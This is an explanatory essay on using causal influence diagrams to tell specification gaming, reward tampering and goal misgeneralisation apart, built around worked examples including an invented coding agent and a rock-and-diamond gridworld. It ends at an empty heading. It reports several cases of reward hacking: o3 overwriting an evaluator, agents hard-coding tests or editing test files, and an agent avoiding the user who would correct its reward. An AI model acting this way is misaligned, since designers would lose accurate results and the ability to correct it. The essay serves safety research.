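# Using causal diagrams to tell apart failures of the objective, the reward signal and the learned goal

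## Three places a trained system can go wrong, and what a causal diagram adds

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision that shows what the decision-maker can observe, what its choice can affect, and which quantity it tries to maximise. AI safety researchers draw these diagrams to work out why a trained system would do something its designers did not want, and whether changing the design would remove that reason.

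Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system called the agent takes actions and receives a number, the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in future. The designer's objective is the task the designers have in mind, such as driving to an address or summarising an article honestly. The training algorithm has no direct access to this objective, so the designers supply an implemented reward function, which is a program, a trained model or a human rater that turns information about the world into a number. That information is called the reward input, and the number is called the observed reward, or reward signal.

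Failures can occur at three places along this route. The score may measure the task badly. The agent may interfere with how the score is produced. Or the score may be right throughout training, and the agent may still learn a different goal that only happened to coincide with it.

### An example of each

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The agent earned the reward by flipping the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking the blocks. The reward function ran as written, but it did not specify the task the designers wanted.

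A flawed score can be much harder to spot than that. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing habit of putting goblins and gremlins into its metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score answers with the creature words higher than answers to the same problem without them. The case is also messier than the Lego block, because the score was flawed and the habit also generalised to conversations where the reward wasn't applied. OpenAI used the reward only under the Nerdy setting, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion outside it.

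*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a clear example of a corrupted score. METR, which evaluates AI models, gave programming-contest problems to OpenAI's o3 model. The model wrote a trivial program and replaced the evaluator with one that always reported success, so the scoring rule never ran and a better rule would not have helped.

The third failure can occur even when the score is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing it for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, so following it was a good way to score. The researchers then replaced it with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. Because the agent had learned to follow the bot, it followed this one too,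 steering skilfully around obstacles while accumulating negative reward that it could observe. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. That is also a failure to generalise, but it is a failure of competence, because the agent was not pursuing any meaningful goal.

The distinction matters because the repairs differ. OpenAI removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered creature words from its training data. The sphere-follower's reward had no error to remove, so the natural remedy is more varied training. This worked in another of Shah and colleagues' experiments. An agent trained only on short episodes kept hoarding shields after the monsters were gone, but an agent trained on longer episodes, which included stretches without monsters, did not.

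These failures are not rare. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings where they could score well by doing something unintended. Every frontier model tested did so at least some of the time in most of the settings. In four pairs of open models, the version with more reinforcement learning exploited its task between 32% and 170% more often than its predecessor. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects cases from the same year that range from hard-coded test answers to attacks on outside companies' computers. It found mixed evidence on whether more capable models do this more often.

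### What the words mean, and to whom

In *specification gaming*, a system gets a high observed reward without doing the intended task because of a flaw in what the designers chose to reward. Krakovna and colleagues define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

*Reward tampering* is getting reward by improperly changing the reward process, so what counts as tampering depends on which changes are considered improper. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, divide it into two kinds. In reward function tampering, the agent alters the reward function or the feedback that trains it. In input tampering, the agent leaves the reward function alone and distorts the information that the function receives.

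*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system whose reward was correct in training competently pursues a wrong goal in new situations. Shah and colleagues explain that training picks one function from a large family because it performs well on the training data, but two functions can do equally well there and differ elsewhere. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation if, in the new setting, the system still has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. They provisionally define a system as capable of a task if a little extra tuning would get it to do the task well. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation does not require the system to represent a goal internally.

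The term *reward hacking* causes most of the confusion. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) first defined it formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, as optimising an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy "unhackable" if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. The definition depends on how the two reward functions rank policies, not on how the agent gets its high score, so it does not distinguish flipping a block from overwriting an evaluator.

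Other authors draw these lines differently. METR uses "reward hacking" for any way a model cheats on a task, including tampering. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, writing for a research group that uses causal models to study AI incentives, use it for optimising a misspecified objective and contrast it with misgeneralisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Fudan University, lists specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. "Gaming" also has a wide and a narrow sense. Krakovna and colleagues count avoiding tampering among the challenges in solving specification gaming, while the tampering paper, which shares three authors with theirs, distinguishes tampering from merely "gaming" a reward function.

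Some of this variation in labels is harmless, but the ambiguity of "reward hacking" is not. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the phrase covers both exploiting a faulty reward during training and cheating by a trained model on a task given to it in words. Either can happen without the other. METR notes in a footnote that a model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation, but it reads the cheating as evidence that cheating was rewarded during training. The essay replies that the evidence does not establish this, because sound rewards might have taught the model persistence, which then led it to cheat when a task was too hard. METR's explanation traces o3's stand-in evaluator to a training reward that could be cheated, while the essay's alternative traces it to a correct reward that taught the wrong lesson. A transcript of the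 act cannot show which explanation is right, because they differ about its causes.

### Structural causal models

To ask about causes precisely one needs a model in which the question has an answer. The usual choice is a structural causal model, and a garden is enough to show how it works. The example comes from Hammond, Everitt and colleagues, in *Causality: A brief introduction*. They treat rain as a background condition; giving it a place of its own makes three variables, each with a function that sets its value:

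- Rain: it rains if the weather is wet. The weather is a background factor, something the model does not explain, and it is wet with probability 0.3.
- Sprinkler: it is on if there is no rain, and off if there is.
- Grass: it is green if it rains or the sprinkler is on, and brown otherwise.

Suppose somebody only watches this garden. The grass is always green, even when the sprinkler is off, because the sprinkler is off only when it rains. They might well conclude that the sprinkler makes no difference.

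An intervention gives a different answer. Intervening on the sprinkler means replacing its function with something else, such as the constant "off", while leaving the functions for rain and grass unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(sprinkler = off). The grass then depends only on the rain and is green with probability 0.3. No amount of observation would reveal the difference between seeing that the sprinkler is off and switching it off without some assumption about which variable drives which.

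A counterfactual goes further than an intervention because it concerns a particular case that has already happened. Suppose the sprinkler is running today and the grass is green, and we want to know what colour the grass would be if somebody had kept the sprinkler off. We first update the background factors on what happened. The sprinkler is on, so it cannot be raining, and the probability of wet weather falls from 0.3 to 0. We then intervene by setting the sprinkler to off. Finally, we predict the colour of the grass using the updated weather and the remaining functions. With no rain and no sprinkler, the grass would be brown, so the probability that it would have been green is 0. This differs from the 0.3 of the plain intervention because the counterfactual keeps the weather that actually occurred.

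*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in giving the general definition of a structural causal model as a tuple ⟨E, V, F, P⟩. V is the set of variables the model explains. E contains one background factor for each of them, which stands for everything the modeller left out. F contains one function for each variable, which computes its value from its direct causes and its own background factor. No variable can cause itself, directly or indirectly. P is a probability distribution over the background factors, which are independent of one another. All the randomness in the model comes from P, because once the background factors have values, the functions determine every variable in V.

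### Causal influence diagrams

So far, the sprinkler has followed a fixed rule. If a gardener controls it instead (Mr Jones, in Hammond and colleagues' version), the model must also represent his choice. A causal influence diagram does this by sorting the nodes of the causal graph into three types. A decision node, drawn as a square, is something the agent sets. A utility node, drawn as a diamond, is a number the agent tries to make large. Everything else is a chance node, drawn as a circle. In the garden, rain is a chance node, the sprinkler is a decision node and the grass is a utility node.

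A solid arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence, so there is one from sprinkler to grass and one from rain to grass. A dotted arrow into a decision node is an information link that shows what the agent knows when it decides. The link from rain to sprinkler means that Mr Jones checks for rain before deciding whether to turn on the sprinkler. If the link were removed, he would have to decide without knowing whether it was raining.

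What Mr Jones chooses is a decision rule, a function from what he observes to what he does. An agent with several decisions has several such rules, and the collection is its policy. Each policy gives the utility an expected value, and an optimal policy is one for which no other does better. If green grass is worth 1 and brown grass 0, the four possible policies compare as follows:

| If it rains | If it is dry | Expected utility |
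|---|---|---|
| off | on | 1 |
| on | on | 1 |
| off | off | 0.3 |
| on | off | 0.3 |

Two policies tie for best because both water the lawn on dry days, and what they do in the rain makes no difference. A tie like this can change the result of the formal tests for incentives, which check what holds under every optimal policy.

The diagram by itself contains no numbers. Everitt, Carey and colleagues call the diagram together with its functions and background factors a structural causal influence model. It has a function for every node except the decisions. A policy supplies the missing functions, giving an ordinary structural causal model in which every question about interventions and counterfactuals has an answer. If no chain of arrows in the diagram leads from the agent's decision to a variable, the agent cannot affect that variable, whatever the functions are. If a chain does exist, the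 agent may or may not affect the variable, since a function may not depend on all of its inputs. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues hold in the tampering paper that a diagram alone can rule out an incentive to tamper but cannot establish one.

For a reinforcement learner, the chance nodes are successive states of the environment, the decision nodes are the agent's actions and the utility nodes are its rewards. Each state depends on the previous state and action, and each reward depends on the current state. A modeller can also add separate nodes for things that people often lump together as "the reward". One is the designer's objective, which the agent neither observes nor maximises. The others are the implemented reward function and the reward input, which both have arrows into the observed reward. Gaming then appears as a mismatch between what the designers want and what the reward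 function rewards in the same state. Tampering requires a path of arrows from the agent's decision into the reward process.

Goal misgeneralisation is harder to represent in the standard diagram, which assumes that the agent maximises its utility nodes. An agent that keeps following an anti-expert while losing reward is not doing that. To capture this failure, the diagram has to include the training that produced the policy, using mechanism nodes, which show how a variable depends on its causes.

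### Where the approach came from

Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed influence diagrams in decision analysis, before people worried about AI, to help those facing a hard choice lay out what they knew and what they cared about. The arrows in those diagrams did not have to be causal. Pearl's work supplied the theory of interventions, and in 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid combined the two into a model with functions at every node except the decisions.

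Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, used causal graphs to classify the ways a reinforcement learner can end up misaligned. They distinguished the designer's true utility function from the agent's, and defined misalignment as the expected difference between the two under the agent's initial policy. The tampering paper, first posted in 2019, replaced that report and recast the analysis in influence diagrams. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) drew the leading proposals for safe advanced AI in one notation so that readers could compare their assumptions. Tom Everitt of DeepMind and Ryan Carey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) founded the Causal Incentives Working Group, which, according to FHI, brought in researchers from Oxford and Toronto. *Agent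 Incentives*, which came out of this collaboration, describes how the purpose of the diagrams changed from helping people make decisions to predicting what a system will do once training has optimised it for an objective.

### Does the label depend on who draws the diagram?

Someone who uses a causal diagram to classify another system's failure is making a claim that others must be able to check, whereas a human decision-maker who draws a poor diagram mostly harms himself. The method's obvious weakness is that every result depends on which variables are in the model. In an example from the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*, a light is wired to a switch. If the switch is a variable in the model, flipping it does not count as intervening on the light, but unscrewing the bulb does, as long as the bulb is not in the model. In the discussion under Hammond and colleagues' post, a defender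 of the approach concedes that causality is "frame dependent, and the variables define the frame". He rightly adds that ordinary language has the same problem, but ordinary language isn't meant to provide exact categories.

A real failure can fit more than one description. Krakovna and colleagues mention an agent that learned, from human feedback, to hold its gripper between the camera and an object so that the evaluator believed it had grasped the object. They present this as specification gaming caused by faulty feedback. A modeller who draws the camera image as the reward input could just as reasonably call it input tampering, because the agent spoiled the information the reward was based on.

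*Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a formal definition of agency that is meant to give modellers principles for drawing these diagrams, so that they rely less on taste. It is unclear whether those principles also determine where to draw the boundary around the reward process. The method should be judged by whether two competent people who model the same system from the same facts arrive at the same label.

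## Choosing the variables and drawing the diagram

Two people who model the same system are more likely to reach the same label if they build their diagrams in the same order. Published papers mostly show finished diagrams, but a workable procedure has four steps:

1. List what the designers value, what the reward process rewards, what the agent controls and what it sees before it acts.
2. Turn each item into a variable with a set of possible values, and check that variable against the rules below.
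3. Draw an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and a dotted information link from whatever the agent sees to its decision.
4. Mark the agent's choice as a decision and the quantity that training maximises as its utility. Leave everything else as a chance node.

Most of the judgement goes into the first two steps.

### A constructed case: the coding agent

The following case and its numbers are invented. Designers ask an agent to write a program, and they reward the agent if the program passes the tests in a file stored next to the code. In half of the tasks, the agent has permission to change that file. It sees whether it has permission and then picks one of three actions. It can try to solve the problem. It can hard-code the answers by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored outputs. Or it can try to edit the test file so that almost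 anything passes.

| Variable | Possible values | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| V, the file permission | writable, read-only | chance, half each |
| A, the action | solve, hard-code, edit | the agent, after seeing V |
| W, the program | correct, hard-coded, broken | A |
| T, the test file | intact, altered | A and V |
| R, the reward | 1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0 | W and T |
| Designer's value | 1 if the program is correct, otherwise 0 | W |

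### Rules for choosing variables

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues give the most compact set of rules in *Discovering Agents* (2022), the full paper on their causal definition of agency. A variable should stand for something that is valuable in itself or that an agent can use as a means. It should be clear how to measure the variable and how to intervene on it. Its values should be mutually exclusive and cover every possible outcome. Variables should also be logically independent, meaning that no value of one logically rules out a value of another.

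Each variable needs to define a clear intervention, and it may fail to do so if it combines components with different effects. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, imagines a trial that compares patients with high and medium total cholesterol and finds less heart disease in the medium group. Total cholesterol has two main components, one harmful to the heart and one protective. "Set total cholesterol to medium" is ambiguous because patients can reach the same medium level in ways that have very different effects. The coding case would have the same defect if a single variable recorded whether the submission passes. A submission could pass because someone corrected the program or because someone altered the test file, and only a correct program is valuable to the designers. Separate variables for the program and the test file remove the ambiguity. Dong adds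 that an intervention can be clear for one effect and unclear for another, so the right variables depend on the purpose of the study. For example, the single variable would be adequate for predicting the reward.

The range of values also depends on what else is in the diagram. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), Kenton and colleagues' source for the rule of logical independence, gives the example of a homeowner whose front door is stuck. If only a solid push opens the door, the modeller needs two values, a solid push or none. If any push at all sets off a burglar alarm, the modeller needs three: no push, a normal push and a solid one. The program in the coding case needs three values for a similar reason. "Correct" and "incorrect" would be enough to work out the designer's value, but hard-coded and broken programs, though both incorrect, get different test results. The case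 also stipulates that the three actions are mutually exclusive. A real agent could hard-code some answers and edit the file too, and its modeller would need another value or a second decision.

Variables must be logically independent. A diagram can't have one variable for "Martha says hello" and another for "Martha says hello loudly", because nobody can set the first to "no" and the second to "yes". In the coding case, this rules out a separate variable for "the agent cheats", because the action "solve" already excludes cheating by definition. The diagram can, however, include both whether the test file is altered and whether its permission is read-only. A read-only file is never altered in the case as described, but an administrator could replace it by hand, so the obstacle is causal and an intervention can override it.

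Things that change over time need a separate variable for each relevant moment. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* describes a careless camper who will go camping in June unless the forest burns in May, and whose campfire will burn the forest if he goes. With a single variable for "there is a fire", the camping and the fire depend on each other, and the equations have no consistent solution. Using separate variables for fire in May and fire in June solves the problem. The coding case separates V from T for the same reason, since V describes the file's permission before the agent acts and T describes its contents afterwards.

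The most important choice for telling gaming from tampering is whether to include intermediate variables. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. A model with variables only for the two throws and the shattering is symmetric between the children, so it cannot identify Suzy's throw as the cause. It must also include variables for whose rock hit. In general, distinguishing two routes to the same result requires a variable that takes different values on each route. In the coding case, that variable is T. Without it, the diagram shows hard-coding and editing only as two actions that can earn reward without a correct program, and doesn't show that editing works by changing the evaluator.

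The modeller must also decide how far downstream to go. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) proposes value sufficiency, the condition that a diagram includes every shared effect of any two of its variables. Vassend treats this as a working assumption that new evidence can overturn. For example, you might learn that orange juice and a medicine you are taking together cause a nasty side effect, so the benefit of drinking the juice depends on whether you take the medicine. The coding case satisfies value sufficiency only if nobody uses the test file again. If the company also relied on those tests to decide what to release, a broken program and an altered file could together cause a bad release, and the diagram would need a node for the release.

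None of these rules singles out one correct diagram. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* states that "Nature does not provide a uniquely correct set of variables", although once the modeller has chosen a set, the world determines which functions correctly describe it. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) warns that the choice of variables is a powerful tool that people can abuse, and that a verbal story does not settle which variables to use. The philosopher James Woodward considers the same problem and argues that some choices are still better than others for causal analysis. One sensible check is to keep adding variables and see whether the verdict stops changing. If adding one plausible variable changes the label given to an AI failure, that label is weak evidence about the system.

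### Adding the arrows and marking the nodes

In their 2019 comparison of safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues say that a chain of arrows should lead from one node to another exactly when an outside intervention on the first could change the second. Replacing the test file could change the reward, so there is an arrow from T to R. Rewriting the program does not change the test file, so there is no arrow from W to T. The finished diagram has arrows from A to W, from A and V to T, from W and T to R, and from W to the designer's value. A dotted information link runs from V to A.

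The diagram has no arrow from the designer's value to the reward. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, explain why with an AI weather reporter that answers questions from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine influences those measurements, but the developers don't measure sunshine. Their feedback cannot depend on it directly, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the training utility. Friedl and colleagues point out that diagrams often leave the developers implicit, even though developers also see only part of the environment. Before drawing an arrow into the reward, a modeller should check that the reward process receives that variable. In the coding case, it receives a program and a test file, but no judgement about whether the program does what the designers wanted.

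A diagram can safely omit some nodes. Reward modelling uses a model trained on human feedback to supply the reward. Everitt and colleagues leave the node for this model out of their diagram to keep it simple, but they had to include the human's preferences. These influence every piece of feedback, so the diagram could not account for the correlation between pieces without them.

The utility in the coding case is R, since that is what training maximises. Everitt and colleagues call an agent's utility "a kind of fiction", because an agent with a frozen policy may receive no reward once it is in use. The diagram can still predict the agent's behaviour if it keeps acting as if it were maximising the training reward. When the authors posted the paper on a researchers' forum, one reader objected that trained agents often pursue something else, and the authors agreed that they should weaken the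 claim. The plain diagram therefore shows what training favours, which may differ from what the agent learned.

### The payoffs

The diagram needs functions before anyone can calculate with it. In the coding case they are as follows:

- Trying to solve the problem gives a correct program with probability 0.6, and otherwise a broken one.
- Hard-coding always gives a hard-coded program.
- Editing always leaves a broken program. If the file is writable it becomes altered, and if it is read-only it stays intact.
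- Intact tests always pass a correct program, never pass a broken one, and pass a hard-coded one with probability 0.8.
- An altered test file passes any program with probability 0.9.

These give the following averages:

| Action | Reward, file writable | Designer's value, file writable | Reward, file read-only | Designer's value, file read-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
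| Hard-code | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Edit | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Editing earns the highest reward when the file is writable, and hard-coding earns the highest when it is not. An agent that follows this policy earns an average reward of 0.85 and never produces a correct program. An agent that always tries to solve the problem earns an average of 0.6, and the designers also get 0.6.

### Where to put the designer's objective

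A diagram of the agent's decision has no obvious place for the designer's objective. Researchers have drawn it as a hidden parameter, as a value node that the agent does not optimise, and as the utility of a second agent.

The modeller can write the reward as R(S; Θ), where S is the state of the world and Θ is a hidden parameter for whatever the function rewards. In the tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues use Θ with a star for the intended reward function and a plain Θ for the implemented one. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, makes the same distinction. Separating the two lets the modeller evaluate the same state under both functions and compare the results. The parameter can also have a probability distribution, which is a good way to represent uncertainty about what the designers want.

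*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses that freedom. It treats the true reward function as a random variable that the agent does not know, and gives the agent a proxy to optimise. It assumes that, given the true reward function, the proxy is independent of the environment. This assumption fits designers who write down a reward once, from their preferences alone. It fits less well if they patch the reward after watching the agent find a loophole, because the patch reflects what they learned about the environment.

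The coding case uses a value node that the agent does not optimise. This is the simplest choice when everyone agrees what the designers want, and it lets the modeller put reward and value side by side in one table. Drawing the node as a diamond could mislead, because no agent in the diagram is trying to maximise it. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm labels a variable as a utility only if some agent would change its decision rule when that variable's function changed, even with the variable's further effects cut off. The coding agent would not respond to a change in what the designers value, so the algorithm would label the designers' value as a chance node. A modeller who wants to keep the diamond should at least give it a different colour.

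The remaining option is to draw the human as a second agent. In an assistance game, a human and an AI system act in the same environment and share one utility, but only the human knows the preferences that determine it. The AI system has to infer them from what the human does. The designer's objective is the AI system's own utility, so the diagram contains no separate score to game, and failures appear as mistakes about what the human wants. If the agent being modelled actually learns from a computed score, this diagram cannot represent specification gaming. Kenton and colleagues' labelling algorithm also fails on shared utilities, wrongly assigning the human's and the AI system's decisions to a single agent.

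### Three frameworks in one notation

Everitt and colleagues built their diagrams of ordinary reinforcement learning, reward modelling and assistance games on the same basic structure of states, actions and rewards, so the differences are easy to find.

The diagram of ordinary reinforcement learning has no node for the human. An agent that already knows how the environment works needs an information link only from the current state. If the agent doesn't know this, the modeller adds hidden parameters for the unknown parts, as well as information links from past states and rewards, because these now carry useful information.

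In reward modelling, the human gives feedback D, which depends on the agent's past states and actions and on the human's hidden preferences. A model M learns from this feedback and supplies the reward, which at step i is M(Sᵢ | D₁, …, Dᵢ₋₁).

In an assistance game, which the paper calls by its older name, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human contributes an action. The agent observes this action, which also changes the next state of the environment. The reward comes directly from the human's preferences, and the agent never observes it.

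The diagrams for assistance games and reward modelling differ mainly in how the human's preferences reach the reward. In an assistance game an arrow runs directly from the preferences to the reward, whereas in reward modelling the preferences affect the reward only through the human's feedback, so whatever distorts the feedback distorts the reward. That feedback also depends on the agent's past behaviour, so a chain of arrows runs from the agent's actions into the process that rewards it. Tampering requires such a chain. The diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed reward function has no such chain, but that may only be because the modeller has assumed that the reward function cannot change.

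A reader in the forum discussion doubted that such comparisons work. He argued that people can divide an AI system's operation into boxes in different ways, so comparing two diagrams means comparing unlike things. His example was the assistance game and iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal in which a stronger system learns to match answers that a human assembles from a weaker system's answers to simpler questions. An author replied that the two proposals are already unlike each other, and that drawing them makes the mismatch apparent. The assistance game is roughly a proposal that the agent somehow infers preferences from actions, whereas iterated distillation and amplification specifies a fairly detailed training criterion.

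The reply is fair about that pair, but when an arrow is missing from one of two diagrams, the reader still has to check the text to find out whether the design is safer or the diagram is just less detailed. Reward modelling and assistance games are easier to compare because their diagrams extend the same basic structure at a similar level of detail.

The same reader also complained that the contents of the boxes usually tell you more about a system than the connections between them. He has a strong point. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, acknowledges that graphical tests show whether an incentive is present, not how strong it is. If an altered test file passed programs with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9, editing the file would be a poor choice, but every arrow in the coding case would stay the same.

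### Common drawing errors

One mistake is to draw the policy as if it were an event. "Edit if the file is writable, otherwise hard-code" is a policy. Only a decision, such as editing the file in one particular task, belongs in a square node. Kenton and colleagues found this error in a diagram by Langlois and Everitt of an agent whose decisions a human can override. The diagram had an information link from the override to a node for the agent's decision rule, which wrongly suggested that the agent saw the override before acting, when it sees only the state. The agent's rule does depend on how overrides generally work, and Kenton and colleagues represent this with an arrow between two mechanism nodes.

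Leaving the real utility out of the model causes a different problem. According to Kenton and colleagues, a labelling procedure will then call the missing utility's parents, the variables that feed into it, utilities instead. A diagram of the coding case without R would suggest that the agent cares about the state of the program and the test file for their own sake.

A modeller can also miscount the agents. Many reinforcement learners have two parts: a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor, which uses those predictions to pick an action. A plausible mistake is to draw only the critic as an agent, with accurate prediction as its goal. Neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's prediction to that goal, so the usual analysis implies that the system isn't trying to influence either. Kenton and colleagues reject that conclusion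 because the actor and critic together plainly do try to influence both. An accurate diagram shows two agents, or merges them into one that acts to get reward.

A missing arrow can be very hard to detect because the diagram may give the right probabilities without it. Carey gives a minimal example in which a decision is 0 or 1, a second variable copies it, and the utility is the sum of the two. Since the copy always equals the decision, one could also write the utility as twice the decision and leave out the arrow from the copy. Both diagrams give the same probabilities under every policy, but only the one with the arrow shows that the agent gains by controlling the copy. Similarly, in the coding case, if we replace the arrow from T to R with arrows from A and V to R and adjust the function for R to match, the payoff table stays the same, but the new diagram implies that altering the test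 file has no effect on the reward. Someone has to swap the test file while holding everything else fixed to find out which diagram is right.

Even a diagram with correct arrows can be read in two ways. *Agent Incentives* proposed that a content recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show where the user model came from. If the model was learned from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change its predictions, and therefore what the recommender maximises. In that case, the recommender may still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way. They conclude that incentive analysis on a plain diagram is trustworthy only when no function other than a decision rule depends on another function.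 The coding case meets this condition as long as the tests stay fixed, but would not if the designers kept rewriting the tests in response to how the agent's hard-coded programs worked.

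## Separating the intended reward, the implemented reward and its input

The coding agent can edit its own tests, so it can change the rule that turns a program into a reward. The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, doesn't allow for this. It has states, actions, probabilities for moving from one state to the next, and a single fixed reward function. In their tampering paper, posted in 2019 and revised in 2021, Everitt and colleagues relax this last assumption in two ways. One of their models lets the agent change the reward function, and the other lets it change the information that the function receives.

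Both models use the same toy world, a grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but not rocks, in a goal area, so the intended reward at each time step is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks there.

### A reward function that changes over time

Everitt and colleagues point out in their comparison of safety frameworks that a physical system computes the reward and is part of the world the agent acts on. A single fixed parameter for the reward function hides this, so the modeller needs a separate parameter for each time step.

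The resulting model keeps the intended parameter Θ* fixed and lets the implemented parameter Θₜ differ from one step t to the next. Each state Sₜ then has two rewards:

- The observed reward is Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ).
- The intended reward is R*ₜ = R(Sₜ; Θ*).

In the gridworld, the parameter is a pair of numbers, one for each kind of object, and the observed reward is

Rₜ = Θ(diamond)ₜ × diamonds in the goal area + Θ(rock)ₜ × rocks in the goal area.

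The intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

The model also includes a probability distribution for how the implemented parameter changes, P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, Θ*, Sₜ, Aₜ). The next parameter depends on the current one because a reward function usually stays the same until something changes it. It depends on the intended parameter because users correct the function towards what they want. It depends on the state and the agent's action because the agent may be able to alter the function or interfere with a correction.

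This single distribution covers both the user's corrections and the agent's meddling. It does not distinguish changes the designers would welcome from those they would not, so the model needs something more to define tampering.

### Which changes count as tampering

Everitt and colleagues use the term "intended-RF conditions" (RF is short for reward function) for conditions that the user explicitly or implicitly assumes, and under which the user hopes the implemented reward function will match the intended one, at least eventually. Typical conditions are that the agent leaves the function's source code alone and does not interfere with the feedback that trains it. In the formal model, the conditions are a set of allowed combinations of state and action. The agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by causing one of the conditions to fail.

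Designers want an agent to ask its user for corrections, and doing so influences the reward function, so not every influence on that function should count as tampering. A mismatch between the implemented and intended functions is not enough to identify tampering either, because designers can create one themselves before the agent has done anything.

The definition of reward function tampering covers a wide range of behaviour. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. A hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer could write its own update, with a reward function that always returns the maximum. The 2019 version of the paper treated interference with feedback as a separate category, but the revision counts it as reward function tampering because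 it also changes the implemented reward function.

The drawback is that somebody has to state the conditions. In the coding case, the file permission can't replace them, because it describes what the agent can do, not what the designers assume it will do. The designers might make the test file writable so that the agent can add tests, while assuming it will not weaken the existing ones. Someone who knew only the permissions could not tell whether a particular edit was tampering.

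### What a reward maximiser does with rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues make the reward function changeable by placing its parameters on two tiles of the board, one for rocks and one for diamonds. When the agent stands on one of these tiles, that tile's parameter switches between −1 and +1. A third tile represents the user, and visiting it sets both parameters to their intended values. At the start of the game, the implemented function mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. The intended-RF conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user and does not visit the parameter tiles.

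A small calculation shows what is at stake. The paper's grid comes with code, DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, whose main level has one diamond, three rocks and four goal tiles. Suppose the agent has these objects, starts with the mistaken reward function, and can push whatever it likes into the goal area. Once everything is in place, each step then brings the following rewards:

| What the agent does first | Reward per diamond | Reward per rock | What it collects | Observed reward | Intended reward |
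|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user | +1 | −1 | the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and both tiles | −1 | +1 | three rocks | 3 | −3 |
| Steps on the diamond tile once | +1 | +1 | everything | 4 | −2 |

The last row matches the behavior Everitt and colleagues describe for an optimal standard agent in their version, which sets both parameters to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. The detour to the tile takes time, but it adds reward at every later step, so it increases the total reward in a long episode.

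Avoiding the user has the worst result for the designers of any misbehaviour in the table, even though the agent never touches the reward function. It still counts as tampering, because the agent keeps a mistaken reward function in place by avoiding the person who would have corrected it. If we removed the user from the grid, the agent could collect the same three rocks for the same rewards without breaking any condition. That would be ordinary specification gaming, which differs from this kind of tampering only in that the agent has no correction to avoid.

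The definition also counts some corrections as tampering. An agent that stepped on both parameter tiles would turn the mistaken function into exactly the intended one, but it would still have tampered, because visiting the tiles breaks a condition. This seems right to methodical designers for the same reason that a bank objects when a customer breaks in to correct an error in his own balance. The bank was relying on the customer not being able to change the balance at all.

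In the causal influence diagram, the problem appears as the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, which runs from the agent's action to its reward through the reward parameter. The designers want the agent to use the path A₁ → S₂ → R₂, in which it earns reward by moving objects. Both paths end at the same reward, and a standard agent prefers whichever brings more of it. The designers prefer the path through S₂ because they care about the states and rarely about the reward parameter itself.

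The path shows only that a standard agent may have a reason to tamper. For example, if the implemented function already gave every state the maximum reward, the agent would gain nothing by changing it. A later test for instrumental control incentives makes this kind of reasoning precise.

### Trained agents find the path

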